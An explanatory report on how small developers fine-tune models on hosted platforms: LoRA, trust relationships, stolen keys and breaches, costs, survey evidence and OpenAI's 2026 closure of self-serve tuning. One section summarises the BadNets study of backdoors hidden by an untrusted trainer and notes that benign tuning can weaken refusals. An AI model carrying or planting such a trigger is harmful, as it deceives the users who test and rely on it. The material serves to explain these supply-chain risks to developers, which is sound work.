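# Fine-tuning on hosted platforms: why small developers depend on them and what that exposes

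## How hosted fine-tuning works and whom it requires a developer to trust

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model that someone else has already trained. The first round of training for a language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next, takes more computing power than most organisations own. A small developer, meaning an individual or firm with no training cluster and no dedicated security team, therefore starts with a finished model, called the base model, and trains it on a modest set of its own examples to produce a tuned model. The developer often sends these examples to a hosted platform, a company that runs the training on its own machines and usually runs the tuned model there afterwards.

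A developer who rents hardware does not have to buy or maintain it. However, several outside organisations can then read the developer's data, change the model or cut off the service, and the developer can observe only a little of what they do.

### One job from start to finish

A ten-person firm, for example, wants a model to draft replies to its customers' support questions. It has 5,000 past conversations and picks a base model with 8 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. At two bytes each, they fill about 16 gigabytes. The model is open-weight, which means users can download its weights and run it elsewhere. On a hosted platform, the firm downloads nothing at this stage because it selects the model from a list and the platform loads its own copy.

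Next the firm uploads its conversations as a file and chooses a training method. On Together AI, a platform that tunes and serves open-weight models, the default is supervised fine-tuning, in which each example pairs an input with one target answer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. The model then receives a customer's question *x* and has to predict the firm's reply *y*, one token at a time. Training adjusts the weights so as to raise

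Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t),

the summed log-probability of each token in the reply, given the question and the reply so far. Platforms usually report this quantity with its sign reversed, as an average per token, and call it the loss. A falling loss means that the model's predictions are moving towards the firm's past replies, mistakes included: if the support staff regularly quoted the wrong refund period, the model will learn to quote it as well.

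Some platforms also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that a scored answer carries perhaps one bit of information, whereas the model can learn from every token of a supervised example.

The firm sets a few options, such as the number of passes through the data and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), and starts the job. It then monitors the job remotely by checking its status, reading an event log and viewing the loss curve. The firm should save the curve, since Fireworks AI, another platform, keeps the per-step figures for only seven days. When the job ends, the tuned model is already a private model in the firm's Together AI project. Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model* describes two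 ways to use it. The firm can open an endpoint, an online address where its software sends questions and gets replies, or download a weights file and run the model elsewhere.

Other services divide the work between customer and platform differently. With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the developer writes the training loop and the loss function on an ordinary computer, and the company's machines carry out the calculations. The company promises "the exact computation you specified". This gives an expert more control over the training instructions, but the developer still cannot see the machines that run them.

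### LoRA, and why many customers can share one base model

Full fine-tuning changes all 8 billion weights, and it needs memory for several further numbers per weight while it runs. A cheaper method came from Microsoft, where Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed what they called low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that multiply the data passing through. LoRA freezes each original matrix W, which has d rows and k columns, and adds the product of two thin ones:

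h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here x is the layer's input and h is its output. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is a small number that the developer or the platform picks. The constant α sets the strength of the addition. Training changes only A and B. Because B starts at zero, the product BA also starts at zero, so the job begins from exactly the base model.

A full update to W has dk numbers, while B and A together have r(d + k). With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, B and A have 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in a full update. According to Thinking Machines, LoRA at rank 256 adds 0.70 billion parameters when applied to all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the size our firm chose. The count is proportional to the rank, so rank 16 adds about 44 million parameters, which fit in a file of under 90 megabytes, called the adapter.

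Whether a change this small can hold what the firm wants to teach depends on the amount of data. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. A rough rule in its *LoRA Primer* is to have at least as many adapter parameters as there are tokens in the target answers. If each of the firm's conversations contains 300 tokens of replies, the total is 1.5 million, so 44 million parameters are well above that minimum. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells a LoRA-only service. A dissenting paper, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025), found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. Two models with equal loss on the training task may therefore still behave differently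 on questions the training data never covered.

Adapters appeal to the platform because customers' models can share one copy of the base model if their adapters are kept separate. The platform could instead merge an adapter by adding BA into W, which requires no extra computation later, but the merged copy can serve only one customer. *CaraServe* (2024) points out that n merged adapters need n copies of the base model. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 tuned versions of GPT-3, a 350-gigabyte model, take about 354 gigabytes as one base plus 100 adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies.

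The computation divides in the same way. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that calculates the computationally heavy part, Wx, for a whole batch of requests at once, whichever customers they come from, and then adds each request's own BAx. The system keeps the adapters in ordinary memory and copies one to the GPU (the processor that runs the model) when a request needs it. One GPU could serve thousands of adapters this way. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public demonstration that ran 25 tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. Training runs can share machines as well, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*.

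Customers who share machines, called tenants, can affect one another. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that mixing adapters of different ranks can badly slow the service. Tenants' privacy may also be at risk, because some systems save memory by reusing the stored intermediate results of one user's prompt for another user's similar prompt. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) warns that such sharing creates serious security vulnerabilities.

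However, a firm's tuned model may not run on a shared base model. Fireworks AI's *Supervised Fine Tuning* guide lists a dedicated deployment as the only supported way to serve a tuned model. The firm gets its own copy of the base model and can either merge one adapter into it or load several onto it. This keeps other tenants' requests off the firm's copy, but the firm must still trust the platform's staff and software.

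### Who can see or change what

Besides the platform, the job depends on the maker of the base model, whoever supplied the examples, and the companies whose data centres the platform rents. It usually also depends on a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models, adapters and datasets.

| Party | Could see | Could change | What the firm can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
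| Base-model maker | Nothing of the job, unless it also runs the platform | Anything the model learned before release | Documentation, licence, the model's answers |
| Model hub | Downloads, and any private files the firm stores there | The files it distributes | Whether a file matches its published fingerprint, if the firm downloads it itself |
| Data suppliers | The examples they supply | Those same examples | Every example, if someone reads them |
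| Hosted platform | Uploaded data, the adapter, questions sent to the endpoint | The base model's copy, the training run, the adapter, access to all of them | Job status, loss curve, the returned file, the model's answers |
| The platform's cloud suppliers | Potentially whatever their machines process | The machines, the software on them and their availability | Almost nothing directly |

The firm can inspect the training data more closely than any other part of the process, because it can open the file and read it. Reading 5,000 conversations at a minute each would take 83 hours, so in practice it will read a sample. It should also count its customers among the data's suppliers, because anyone who has written to the support desk has contributed text to the training set.

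The firm can check almost nothing about the base model. The platform fetched the weights, perhaps from a hub or from the maker, and the firm sees only a name in a menu. Even if the name is correct and the file is intact, the firm can tell little about what the maker's training put into the model's 8 billion parameters.

Cloud suppliers are the easiest party to overlook, because the firm has no contract with them. Fireworks, for example, signed a multi-year agreement to run its service on the machines of Firmus (2026), a company with data centres in Asia. Whoever controls such machines has considerable power. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) assumes an adversary who controls the host computer, storage and network, and who may swap files or redirect secret keys to another machine. Its remedy is a processor feature that shields a running program from the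 host and produces signed evidence of what is running. The design does not cover side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) or denial of service. In the experiment, the cloud platform reported its own version as out of date, and the researchers had to set their checks to accept that. A ten-person firm is unlikely to set up such protection, so it relies on the platform's choice of cloud supplier.

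Outsiders are a threat mostly because they can gain one of these positions. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component or service the victim relies on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), sorts attackers by what they can access: the training data, the weights, adapters that they publish for others to download, or only the platform's upload interface. An attacker who poisons a public dataset needs no access to the platform.

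### Stolen data, altered behaviour and lost access

What can go wrong falls under three headings, and the firm would find out about each in a different way.

A model keeps working as before when someone steals data or keys. A key is a secret string that identifies a customer to a service, and anyone who holds it can act as that customer. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left one in a public code repository. The key gave access to at least 60 private and fine-tuned models, some apparently tuned on SpaceX and Tesla data, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). The security company GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. Customers of a breached platform may also have to wait to learn what was taken. After a 2026 breach, Fireworks at first found no sign that intruders had reached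 customers' models or datasets. It later reported that they had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete models for some accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. A second intrusion that October came through an outside cloud provider, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

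Altered behaviour means that the model answers differently from how the firm's data and instructions should have made it answer. An intruder at a hub or platform could cause this by replacing a file. After a breach in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models, so by the company's account the incident was theft. Behaviour can also be altered without an attacker. Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless training examples can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, which the loss curve would not show.

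By contrast, a developer notices lost access immediately. Anyscale, a platform that once sold tuning and serving on shared models, ended multi-tenant access on 1 August 2024 and moved the service to dedicated machines, according to its *Fine-tuning API* page. A firm that has downloaded its adapter is better placed than one that has not, but the adapter is a correction to the weights of one particular base model and is useless without that model.

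### BadNets and the dishonest trainer

Altered behaviour is the hardest of these harms to detect, and the standard explanation of why predates the sale of chatbot fine-tuning. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who sends a training set and a network design to an outside trainer and gets weights back. She does not fully trust the trainer, so she accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on examples she has kept to herself. The paper also describes a user who downloads a pretrained network from a public repository and retrains part of it for a new task. In both cases the attacker wants the network to pass the accuracy check but contain a backdoor, which is hidden misbehaviour that occurs only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called a trigger.

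Their main experiment used a detector for U.S. traffic signs, trained on 8,612 images in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. To plant the backdoor, they added copies of training images with a picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, either a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. A detector trained without the backdoor averaged 90.0% on ordinary images, and the three backdoored ones averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. When a stop sign carried the trigger, the backdoored detectors classified it as a speed limit 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the time. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck to it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

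One of the three backdoored detectors did give a clue. The detector with the bomb trigger scored only 76.3% on ordinary speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the clean detector. But a user who outsources training has no clean version to compare with the one she receives. Our firm has the same problem when it tests its tuned model on conversations it held back. A good result rules out a botched job but provides very little evidence about a trigger that none of those conversations contains.

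The second experiment tested whether the backdoor would survive when a user retrained the U.S. network, on clean images only, to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% scored by a network retrained from one without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network, so the backdoor survived in a much weaker form. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract required a stronger attack, in which the researchers multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20. That version scored 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on ordinary ones.

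The retraining left the network's early, image-processing layers unchanged, and the neurons that recognised the trigger were in the last of those layers. The backdoor therefore survived partly because the user chose not to retrain them. LoRA also leaves the base weights unchanged, although the term it adds can counteract their effect. The Swedish figures can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in language models. Li and colleagues found that some attacks on weights that had worked on earlier language models were much less effective on recent ones.

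Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained pretrained networks in 2017. The most popular source, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models. Ideally, each entry would include a hash, a fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does, but 22 of the linked entries had none. For one well-known model, the published hash did not match the file users were downloading. The researchers suspected an innocent update, but none of the 24 comments on the entry, which also had 49 stars, mentioned the mismatch.

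## Deciding whether to fine-tune and whether to rent the machines

Training a model from scratch would free a firm from having to trust a base-model maker, but it costs more than almost any small developer can pay. Doing without fine-tuning is often practical, and the firm would not have to send thousands of past conversations to a training service. Whether to fine-tune depends more on the price of running the tuned model afterwards than on the price of the training job.

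### The cost of training from scratch

A standard rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which accounts for two of the six operations. Working out how to correct the weight takes about four more.

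The rule gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations for training a model of 8 billion parameters, the size our support firm chose, on 15 trillion tokens of text. An H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. Chips in a real run fall well short of that because they wait for data and for one another. If utilisation, the share of top speed they sustain, is 40%, the run takes 500,000 GPU-hours, or 57 years on a single chip, and costs $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

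The 40% is realistic, since *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39–42% for two small models trained on chips of the same generation. But the $2 rate is now too low. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) puts the median H100 price in November 2026 at $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved, which raises the bill to between $1.6 million and $2 million. Prices also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents by the spring of 2026.

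A reported run suggests that even these figures are optimistic. *Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule predicts 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the reported 6.74 × 10²⁴. At 40% utilisation, the predicted operations would take 4.4 million GPU-hours, but the main run used about 6 million, not counting failures and downtime. The model's developers estimated that a realistic schedule, including overheads, would be 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, twice the predicted time. If an 8-billion-parameter run also took twice its predicted time, it would need a million GPU-hours and cost about $3.9 million at November's median price.

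None of this includes the trial runs before the main one, the engineers' pay, the work of collecting and cleaning 15 trillion tokens, or the machines that run the finished model. Mint reported that Arcee AI, a company with about 30 staff, budgeted roughly $20 million for its largest model and trained it for 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The company had bet much of its remaining cash on the model, which still trails the leading closed models on many tests.

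Much cheaper runs exist, but they produce smaller models or use far less text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) puts the cost of a 6.9-billion-parameter research model at about $35,000, for 20,000 GPU-hours at $1.75 each. That model was trained on about 550 billion tokens, less than 4% of the amount in the estimate above. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens for under $6,900, using Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming chips. That figure covers only hours of active training and works out to about 31 cents per GPU-hour. At Sarı's median of 72 cents for the same chip, the same hours would cost about $16,000.

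A small firm could afford that, but perhaps not the expertise. Luo and colleagues reached that figure by combining low-precision arithmetic, an unusual training algorithm and a carefully ordered dataset, and an investment company gave them computing time. Their best model approached the scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model that the support firm could download for free.

### The cost of the firm's own job

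Fine-tuning is cheap because the dataset is tiny. The firm has 5,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each and trains on them three times, so the model processes 15 million tokens. The rule gives 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of the computation needed to train the model from scratch. One H100 at 40% utilisation would finish in half an hour and cost about $2 at November's median price. LoRA needs somewhat less computation.

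Hosted platforms charge a few times that amount and supply the software. In July 2026, Together AI charged $0.48 per million training tokens for LoRA on models of up to 16 billion parameters, according to Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026), and Fireworks charged $0.50, according to Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026). The firm's job would cost $7.20 on Together AI or $7.50 on Fireworks. Even on a model with more than 300 billion parameters, it would cost $150 at Fireworks' rate of $10 per million tokens.

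Platforms usually pack several short examples into one long sequence, and turning packing off can multiply the bill. According to Together AI's *Pricing*, the company then bills every example at the maximum sequence length. With a maximum of 8,192 tokens, the firm would pay about $59 for 123 million tokens, instead of paying for 15 million. The exact price appears only after the platform has converted the text into tokens, so the firm should check it then. If the firm cancels, it pays for the tokens processed up to that point.

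At these prices, staff time is the larger expense. Reading every conversation would take 83 hours and, at $30 an hour, cost about $2,500, enough to pay for more than 300 training jobs.

### Prompting, retrieval, hosted tuning and the firm's own GPUs

The firm can try to get the replies it wants without changing the model's weights. Prompting means writing instructions, and perhaps a few example replies, that go to the model with each customer's question. In retrieval, often called RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), software also searches the firm's documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. If the firm does fine-tune, it can use a hosted platform or run the training software itself on GPUs that it owns or rents.

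| Option | Cost | Skills needed | Data handed over | Control kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | About $4–6 per 1,000 replies from a large open-weight model | Clear writing, and checking replies against real questions | The instructions and each customer's question | The prompt, which the firm can take to another provider |
| Retrieval | As for prompting, plus longer prompts and upkeep of the search index | Ordinary programming, and keeping documents up to date | As for prompting, plus the retrieved passages, or the whole library if an outside service stores it | The documents, which the firm can correct or delete at any time |
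| Hosted fine-tuning | About $7–60 per job, then up to $5,760 a month for a dedicated GPU | Preparing examples and testing the result | All the training conversations, and later questions if the platform runs the model | The adapter, if the platform lets the firm download it |
| Own or rented GPUs | A few dollars per job on a rented GPU, then about $520–2,800 a month to keep one running | All of the above, plus installing, securing and repairing the software | Nothing on owned machines; on rented ones, whatever the machines' owner can reach | The files, the software and the timing of every change |

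A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computer can use prompting and retrieval without sending anything to an outside company, but small developers usually send their prompts to a provider.

Retrieval works best for facts that change. If the refund period goes from 30 days to 14, the firm edits one document and the next reply can use the new figure. A tuned model that learned "30 days" from old conversations may keep repeating it until the firm corrects the examples and trains again. Fine-tuning is more useful for habits that are hard to spell out in instructions, such as a tone of voice, or for a fixed format the model must follow thousands of times. A firm can also use both, with the tuned model writing in the firm's style and the retrieved passage supplying the refund period.

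The firm can also use a hosted platform only for training. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) recommends training on Together AI, then copying the adapter to local machines and running it there. The platform still receives the training conversations, but the questions customers ask later stay inside the firm.

Renting a bare GPU saves money mainly after training. At the median price, an H100 costs about $2,800 for a 30-day month. Fireworks lists a dedicated H100 at $8 an hour, or $5,760 for the same month. It charges one and a half times as much for deployments restricted to a region, which matters to a firm that has promised customers their data will stay in Europe, for example. A developer who rents a bare GPU has to use the saving to pay someone to update the software and restart it when it fails at night.

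Interruptible machines (spot instances) are cheaper still. Sarı found a typical discount of 46% on the generation of chips that includes the H100. A half-hour training run can survive an interruption, but a service that answers customers can't rely on such a machine. Prices also vary widely between suppliers. Sarı's listings for the H200, a close relative of the H100, ran from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour.

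### How many replies make a small tuned model cheaper

The comparison that matters is between a large general model, which charges for each token, and a small tuned one, which may need a GPU whether or not anyone is asking it questions. If the tuned model has a fixed monthly cost F, and each reply costs c_L on the large model and c_S on the small one, the two bills are equal at

V = F / (c_L − c_S)

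replies a month. Above that number, the tuned model is cheaper.

Suppose a support question with its history takes 700 tokens and the reply takes 300. The large model also needs 2,000 tokens of instructions and examples, which the tuned model doesn't need. Doolpa, a secondary source, lists large open-weight models on Fireworks from $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. Some of Doolpa's figures may be out of date, since it lists a dedicated H100 at a dollar less than Fireworks does. At Doolpa's rates, a reply from the large model costs 0.57 cents. Fireworks typically charges half price for input it has recently processed and stored. If that discount applies to the repeated instructions and examples, the cost falls to 0.40 cents.

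| Where the tuned model runs | Fixed cost per month | Break-even without the discount | Break-even with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks H100, always on | $5,760 | 1.0 million replies | 1.4 million replies |
| Fireworks H100, working hours only | $1,584 | 276,000 | 396,000 |
| Rented H100, always on | $2,822 | 492,000 | 705,000 |
| Rented RTX 5090, always on | $518 | 90,000 | 130,000 |

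The working-hours row assumes 22 eight-hour days, plus an hour each day because Fireworks by default shuts down a deployment only after it has been idle for an hour. A million replies a month is about 23 a minute on average, which one H100 should manage with a model of this size. A firm that receives 5,000 questions a month would pay $20 to $29 for the large model, so it would have no financial reason to keep a dedicated GPU.

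The break-even point is lower when the general model is more expensive. If the firm were using a proprietary model at five times the prices above, an always-on Fireworks H100 would pay for itself at about 200,000 replies a month without the discount. That is still far more than a ten-person firm's support desk is likely to handle.

The result changes if the platform lets tuned models share machines and bills them by the token. Doolpa gives a price of $0.20 per million tokens for models of 4 to 16 billion parameters, so each reply from the tuned model would cost 0.02 cents. A $7.50 training job would then pay for itself within about 2,000 replies. It is unclear whether the firm can get that price. Runpod, a competitor, writes that Fireworks serves tuned models at the same price as base models, but according to Fireworks' own guide, tuned models are supported only on dedicated deployments.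 Both can be true if the equal price is the hourly GPU rate. A firm should find out how the platform bills for serving before it uploads anything.

The cost of labour can outweigh all of these differences. If an engineer spends 40 hours preparing and testing the tuned model at $100 an hour, the firm needs about a million replies to recover the $4,000, even at the shared-machine price. Quality matters even more, because a minute of a support worker's time at $30 an hour costs 50 cents, roughly a hundred times the price of a reply from the large model. The saving disappears if support workers spend even slightly longer correcting the small model's drafts.

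### Whether newer models have made fine-tuning unnecessary

OpenAI has changed its advice on whether to fine-tune. It once reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since it opened its fine-tuning service in August 2023. In a 2025 guide for businesses, it compared a standard GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit. In 2026 it began to close the self-serve version of the service, as its deprecations page confirms. OpenAI told developers in an email that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

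OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because a customer who relies on prompting pays it for every token of a long prompt. Some customers disputed the claim about cost. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), one developer complained that OpenAI's new models in 2026 had become much more expensive to call, and another asked whether the money spent on a tuned model would be wasted once its base model was retired. We can't tell from forum posts how many customers were affected.

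Companies that sell tuning of open-weight models argue the opposite. Lin Qiao, who runs Fireworks, told Observer that most valuable data is private, that general models have never seen it, and that her customers get better quality at "five to ten times lower cost". The article doesn't describe any workload or test behind the figure. The break-even calculations above show that such a saving is possible at high volume on busy machines, but a firm with few queries could pay many times more.

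Snowflake, a data-storage company that now sells a tuning service, advertises costs up to 61% lower than its rivals'. That figure compares tuning services and doesn't show whether a customer needs tuning. Sellers also use ownership as a selling point, but Snowflake keeps the weights in its managed environment and presents this as a safeguard. A buyer who wants to own the model should therefore ask whether it can take the weights out.

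The best evidence from people who don't sell tuning is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Fourteen teams used existing models without tuning their weights, five used supervised fine-tuning, and one used reinforcement learning. Teams that avoided tuning said it took a lot of work and they would have to repeat it whenever the base model changed. Two said existing models already did what they needed.

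The teams that fine-tuned tended to have specific reasons. One maintained computer infrastructure and had so many requests that a closed model was prohibitively expensive, and its company already owned GPUs. Others had specialised business knowledge to teach the model, or large clients who could supply training data. Three of the four teams with a strict limit on response time had tuned their models. Four of the five teams that used supervised fine-tuning also kept an untuned model for part of the work. For most teams, running a large model cost a negligible amount compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time it saved, which weakens the sellers' argument about price for low-volume work.

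Pan and colleagues found their first teams through their own professional contacts, and the sample included global companies, so the proportions may not hold for small developers. The reasons probably apply to them better, since a firm without a dedicated engineer would find it even harder to keep retraining a model.

Two surveys of AI engineers found similar rates of fine-tuning. Notion, a software company, ran one in May and June 2026 with the investor Amplify Partners and the web-hosting company Vercel. Of its 1,053 respondents, 80% used prompting to adapt a model's behaviour, 49% used retrieval and 26% used fine-tuning, while 17% used fine-tuned open-weight models. In the 2025–2026 survey by DataTalks.Club, a community for data engineers, 29% used fine-tuning and 71% used retrieval.

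These numbers are weak evidence that fine-tuning has declined since *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025), which found that 41% of respondents fine-tuned their models. The 2025 and 2026 surveys had different respondents and worded the question differently. Reported use of retrieval also fell between the two surveys, from 70% to 49%, although DataTalks.Club's figure stayed near the older level. The change in wording may explain much of both declines.

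The 2026 results also have limitations. Notion reports that 54% of respondents use open-weight models, while Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) gives 45% from the same survey. Notion added the share who use these models unmodified to the share who fine-tune them, so its figure may double-count people who do both. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, cautions that the results describe the respondents and not the industry. Since the respondents build AI products, the share of ordinary small firms that fine-tune is probably well below a quarter.

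Neither the surveys nor the interviews compared the accuracy of a tuned small model with that of a well-prompted large one on the same task. The support firm would have to make that comparison itself, by giving both models the same past questions and having its staff judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The training job would cost less than $10, but the firm would have to upload its customers' conversations to run it, so it makes sense to test prompting and retrieval first and upload the conversations only if the replies still have faults that more examples could plausibly fix.

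## Choosing a platform that can be left

If prompting and retrieval leave faults that training could fix, the support firm has to choose a platform to run the training. The price hardly matters, since the two platforms compared above differ by 30 cents. The firm should care more about what it would still have if the platform closed, dropped the base model or refused to serve it, which OpenAI's customers had to work out in 2026.

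### How OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service

OpenAI announced the closure on 7 May 2026 and carried it out in steps. From that day, organisations that had never tuned a model could not start. On 2 July, OpenAI also shut out organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. For example, a shop that had tuned a model for Christmas returns and left it idle since January could no longer retrain it.

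On 18 November, OpenAI still said that all other customers could start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that OpenAI then brought the cutoff forward to 15 December. If so, those customers lost 22 days and had less than four weeks' warning.

Models that customers have already tuned keep running only until OpenAI shuts down the base model. On 14 October, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every tuned version of them, on 14 January 2027. These appear to have been the last models that customers could tune. A customer wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised tuning was available only on GPT-4.1 variants, but a list of tunable models in another thread, *Deprecation notice*, also includes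 GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Either way, a model trained just before the December cutoff will run for about 30 days.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. In May, a forum contributor expected six months' notice for the GPT-4.1 series, but the October notice gave only three. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI did not explain the shorter period.

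An earlier group of tuned models got the full six months' notice. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 to shut down on 23 October. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that the o4-mini base model was shut down on schedule. OpenAI does not redirect requests for a retired model to a newer one, so software that still uses the old name gets an error. A firm that missed the email would find out when its software for drafting support replies stopped working.

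OpenAI's wording made the dates harder to interpret. According to its fine-tuning timeline, tuned models stop only when the base model is "deprecated", but OpenAI defines a model as deprecated from the day it announces the model's retirement. Read literally, the timeline meant that tuned models would stop working in April. They still worked in October, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). Customers should go by the shutdown date and check whether the tuned version has a separate one, because babbage-002 shut down on 28 September, 25 days before its tuned versions.

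Old reassurances can also mislead. When OpenAI stopped new training on babbage-002 and davinci-002 in 2024, it told customers that existing tuned models were "not affected by this deprecation". The 2024 deprecation did not affect them, but they were on the October 2026 list.

Customers had lost tuned models before. In August 2023, OpenAI replaced its original fine-tuning interface and announced that every model trained through the old one would become inaccessible on 4 January 2024. Customers had about four and a half months to train new ones, and could at least do so on the same platform.

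### Why the recommended replacement was not enough

OpenAI lists a replacement for each model it retires. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, it recommended GPT-5.4 nano, which self-serve customers could not fine-tune. Sawers reports that OpenAI had confirmed it would add no new models to the fine-tuning service during the wind-down.

The behaviour a model learns from a customer's examples is stored only in that model's weights, so a replacement model doesn't have it. The customer has to describe the same behaviour in a prompt, which may have already failed before it tried fine-tuning. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who had tuned GPT-4.1 to play a character wrote that prompting and retrieval weren't enough to keep the personality consistent. The user didn't report testing a newer model, so the comment doesn't show whether a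 replacement could keep it consistent.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. For the four models that end in January, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, which TecAdmin lists at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, a 700-token question and a 300-token reply, the support firm would pay 0.04 cents per reply, or about $2 for 5,000 replies. This estimate excludes any tokens the model uses to reason before it answers. Digital Matters warns that Luna reasons by default, which can slow replies, raise the bill and break older software that relies on the model to call other programs. A customer can set the reasoning effort to "none", but then has to test whether the replies are still good enough.

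A replacement can also be short-lived. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.4 nano on 1 April 2027, so a customer who moved to it on 23 October would have to move again after 160 days.

If a customer tuned a model only to get a consistent format, a newer model with good instructions may work just as well, as OpenAI argues. A customer that still needs a tuned model has to take its training examples to another company.

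### What a customer holds after a shutdown

Whether a customer can move a tuned model off a platform depends first on the base model. GPT-4.1 is a closed model, meaning OpenAI does not publish its weights. Even if customers could download the adapter, they would have no base model to attach it to. The same limit applies to tuning Google's Gemini on Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock, two services that Sawers lists as still open to business customers.

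Two companies can sell access to the same closed model for different lengths of time. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Foundry service, plans to keep tuned GPT-4o models running until 31 March 2027, 76 days longer than OpenAI. It said training would continue until at least the end of September 2026. However, Microsoft accepted new fine-tuning customers for GPT-4o only until 31 March 2026. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced the closure of its fine-tuning service, too late for its customers to move to Foundry unless they already had an account there.

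An open-weight base model is available elsewhere, but the customer needs to know whether the platform will return the trained weights. Crusoe, a cloud company, says it returns them as .safetensors files, a common format for model weights, which customers can download or run on Crusoe's machines, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*. Together AI also offers a download, as described above.

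Snowflake keeps the weights. According to *Cortex Trainingの概要*, the Japanese announcement of its tuning service, the training data and the optimiser's state (the running figures needed to resume training) also stay inside Snowflake's managed environment. A customer that leaves without an export has to train again but can reuse some of its work, because Snowflake accepts training scripts written for common open-source software such as Hugging Face's TRL. The service was still in public preview, a stage at which companies often change or withdraw a product.

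| Service | Base models | What the customer has after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
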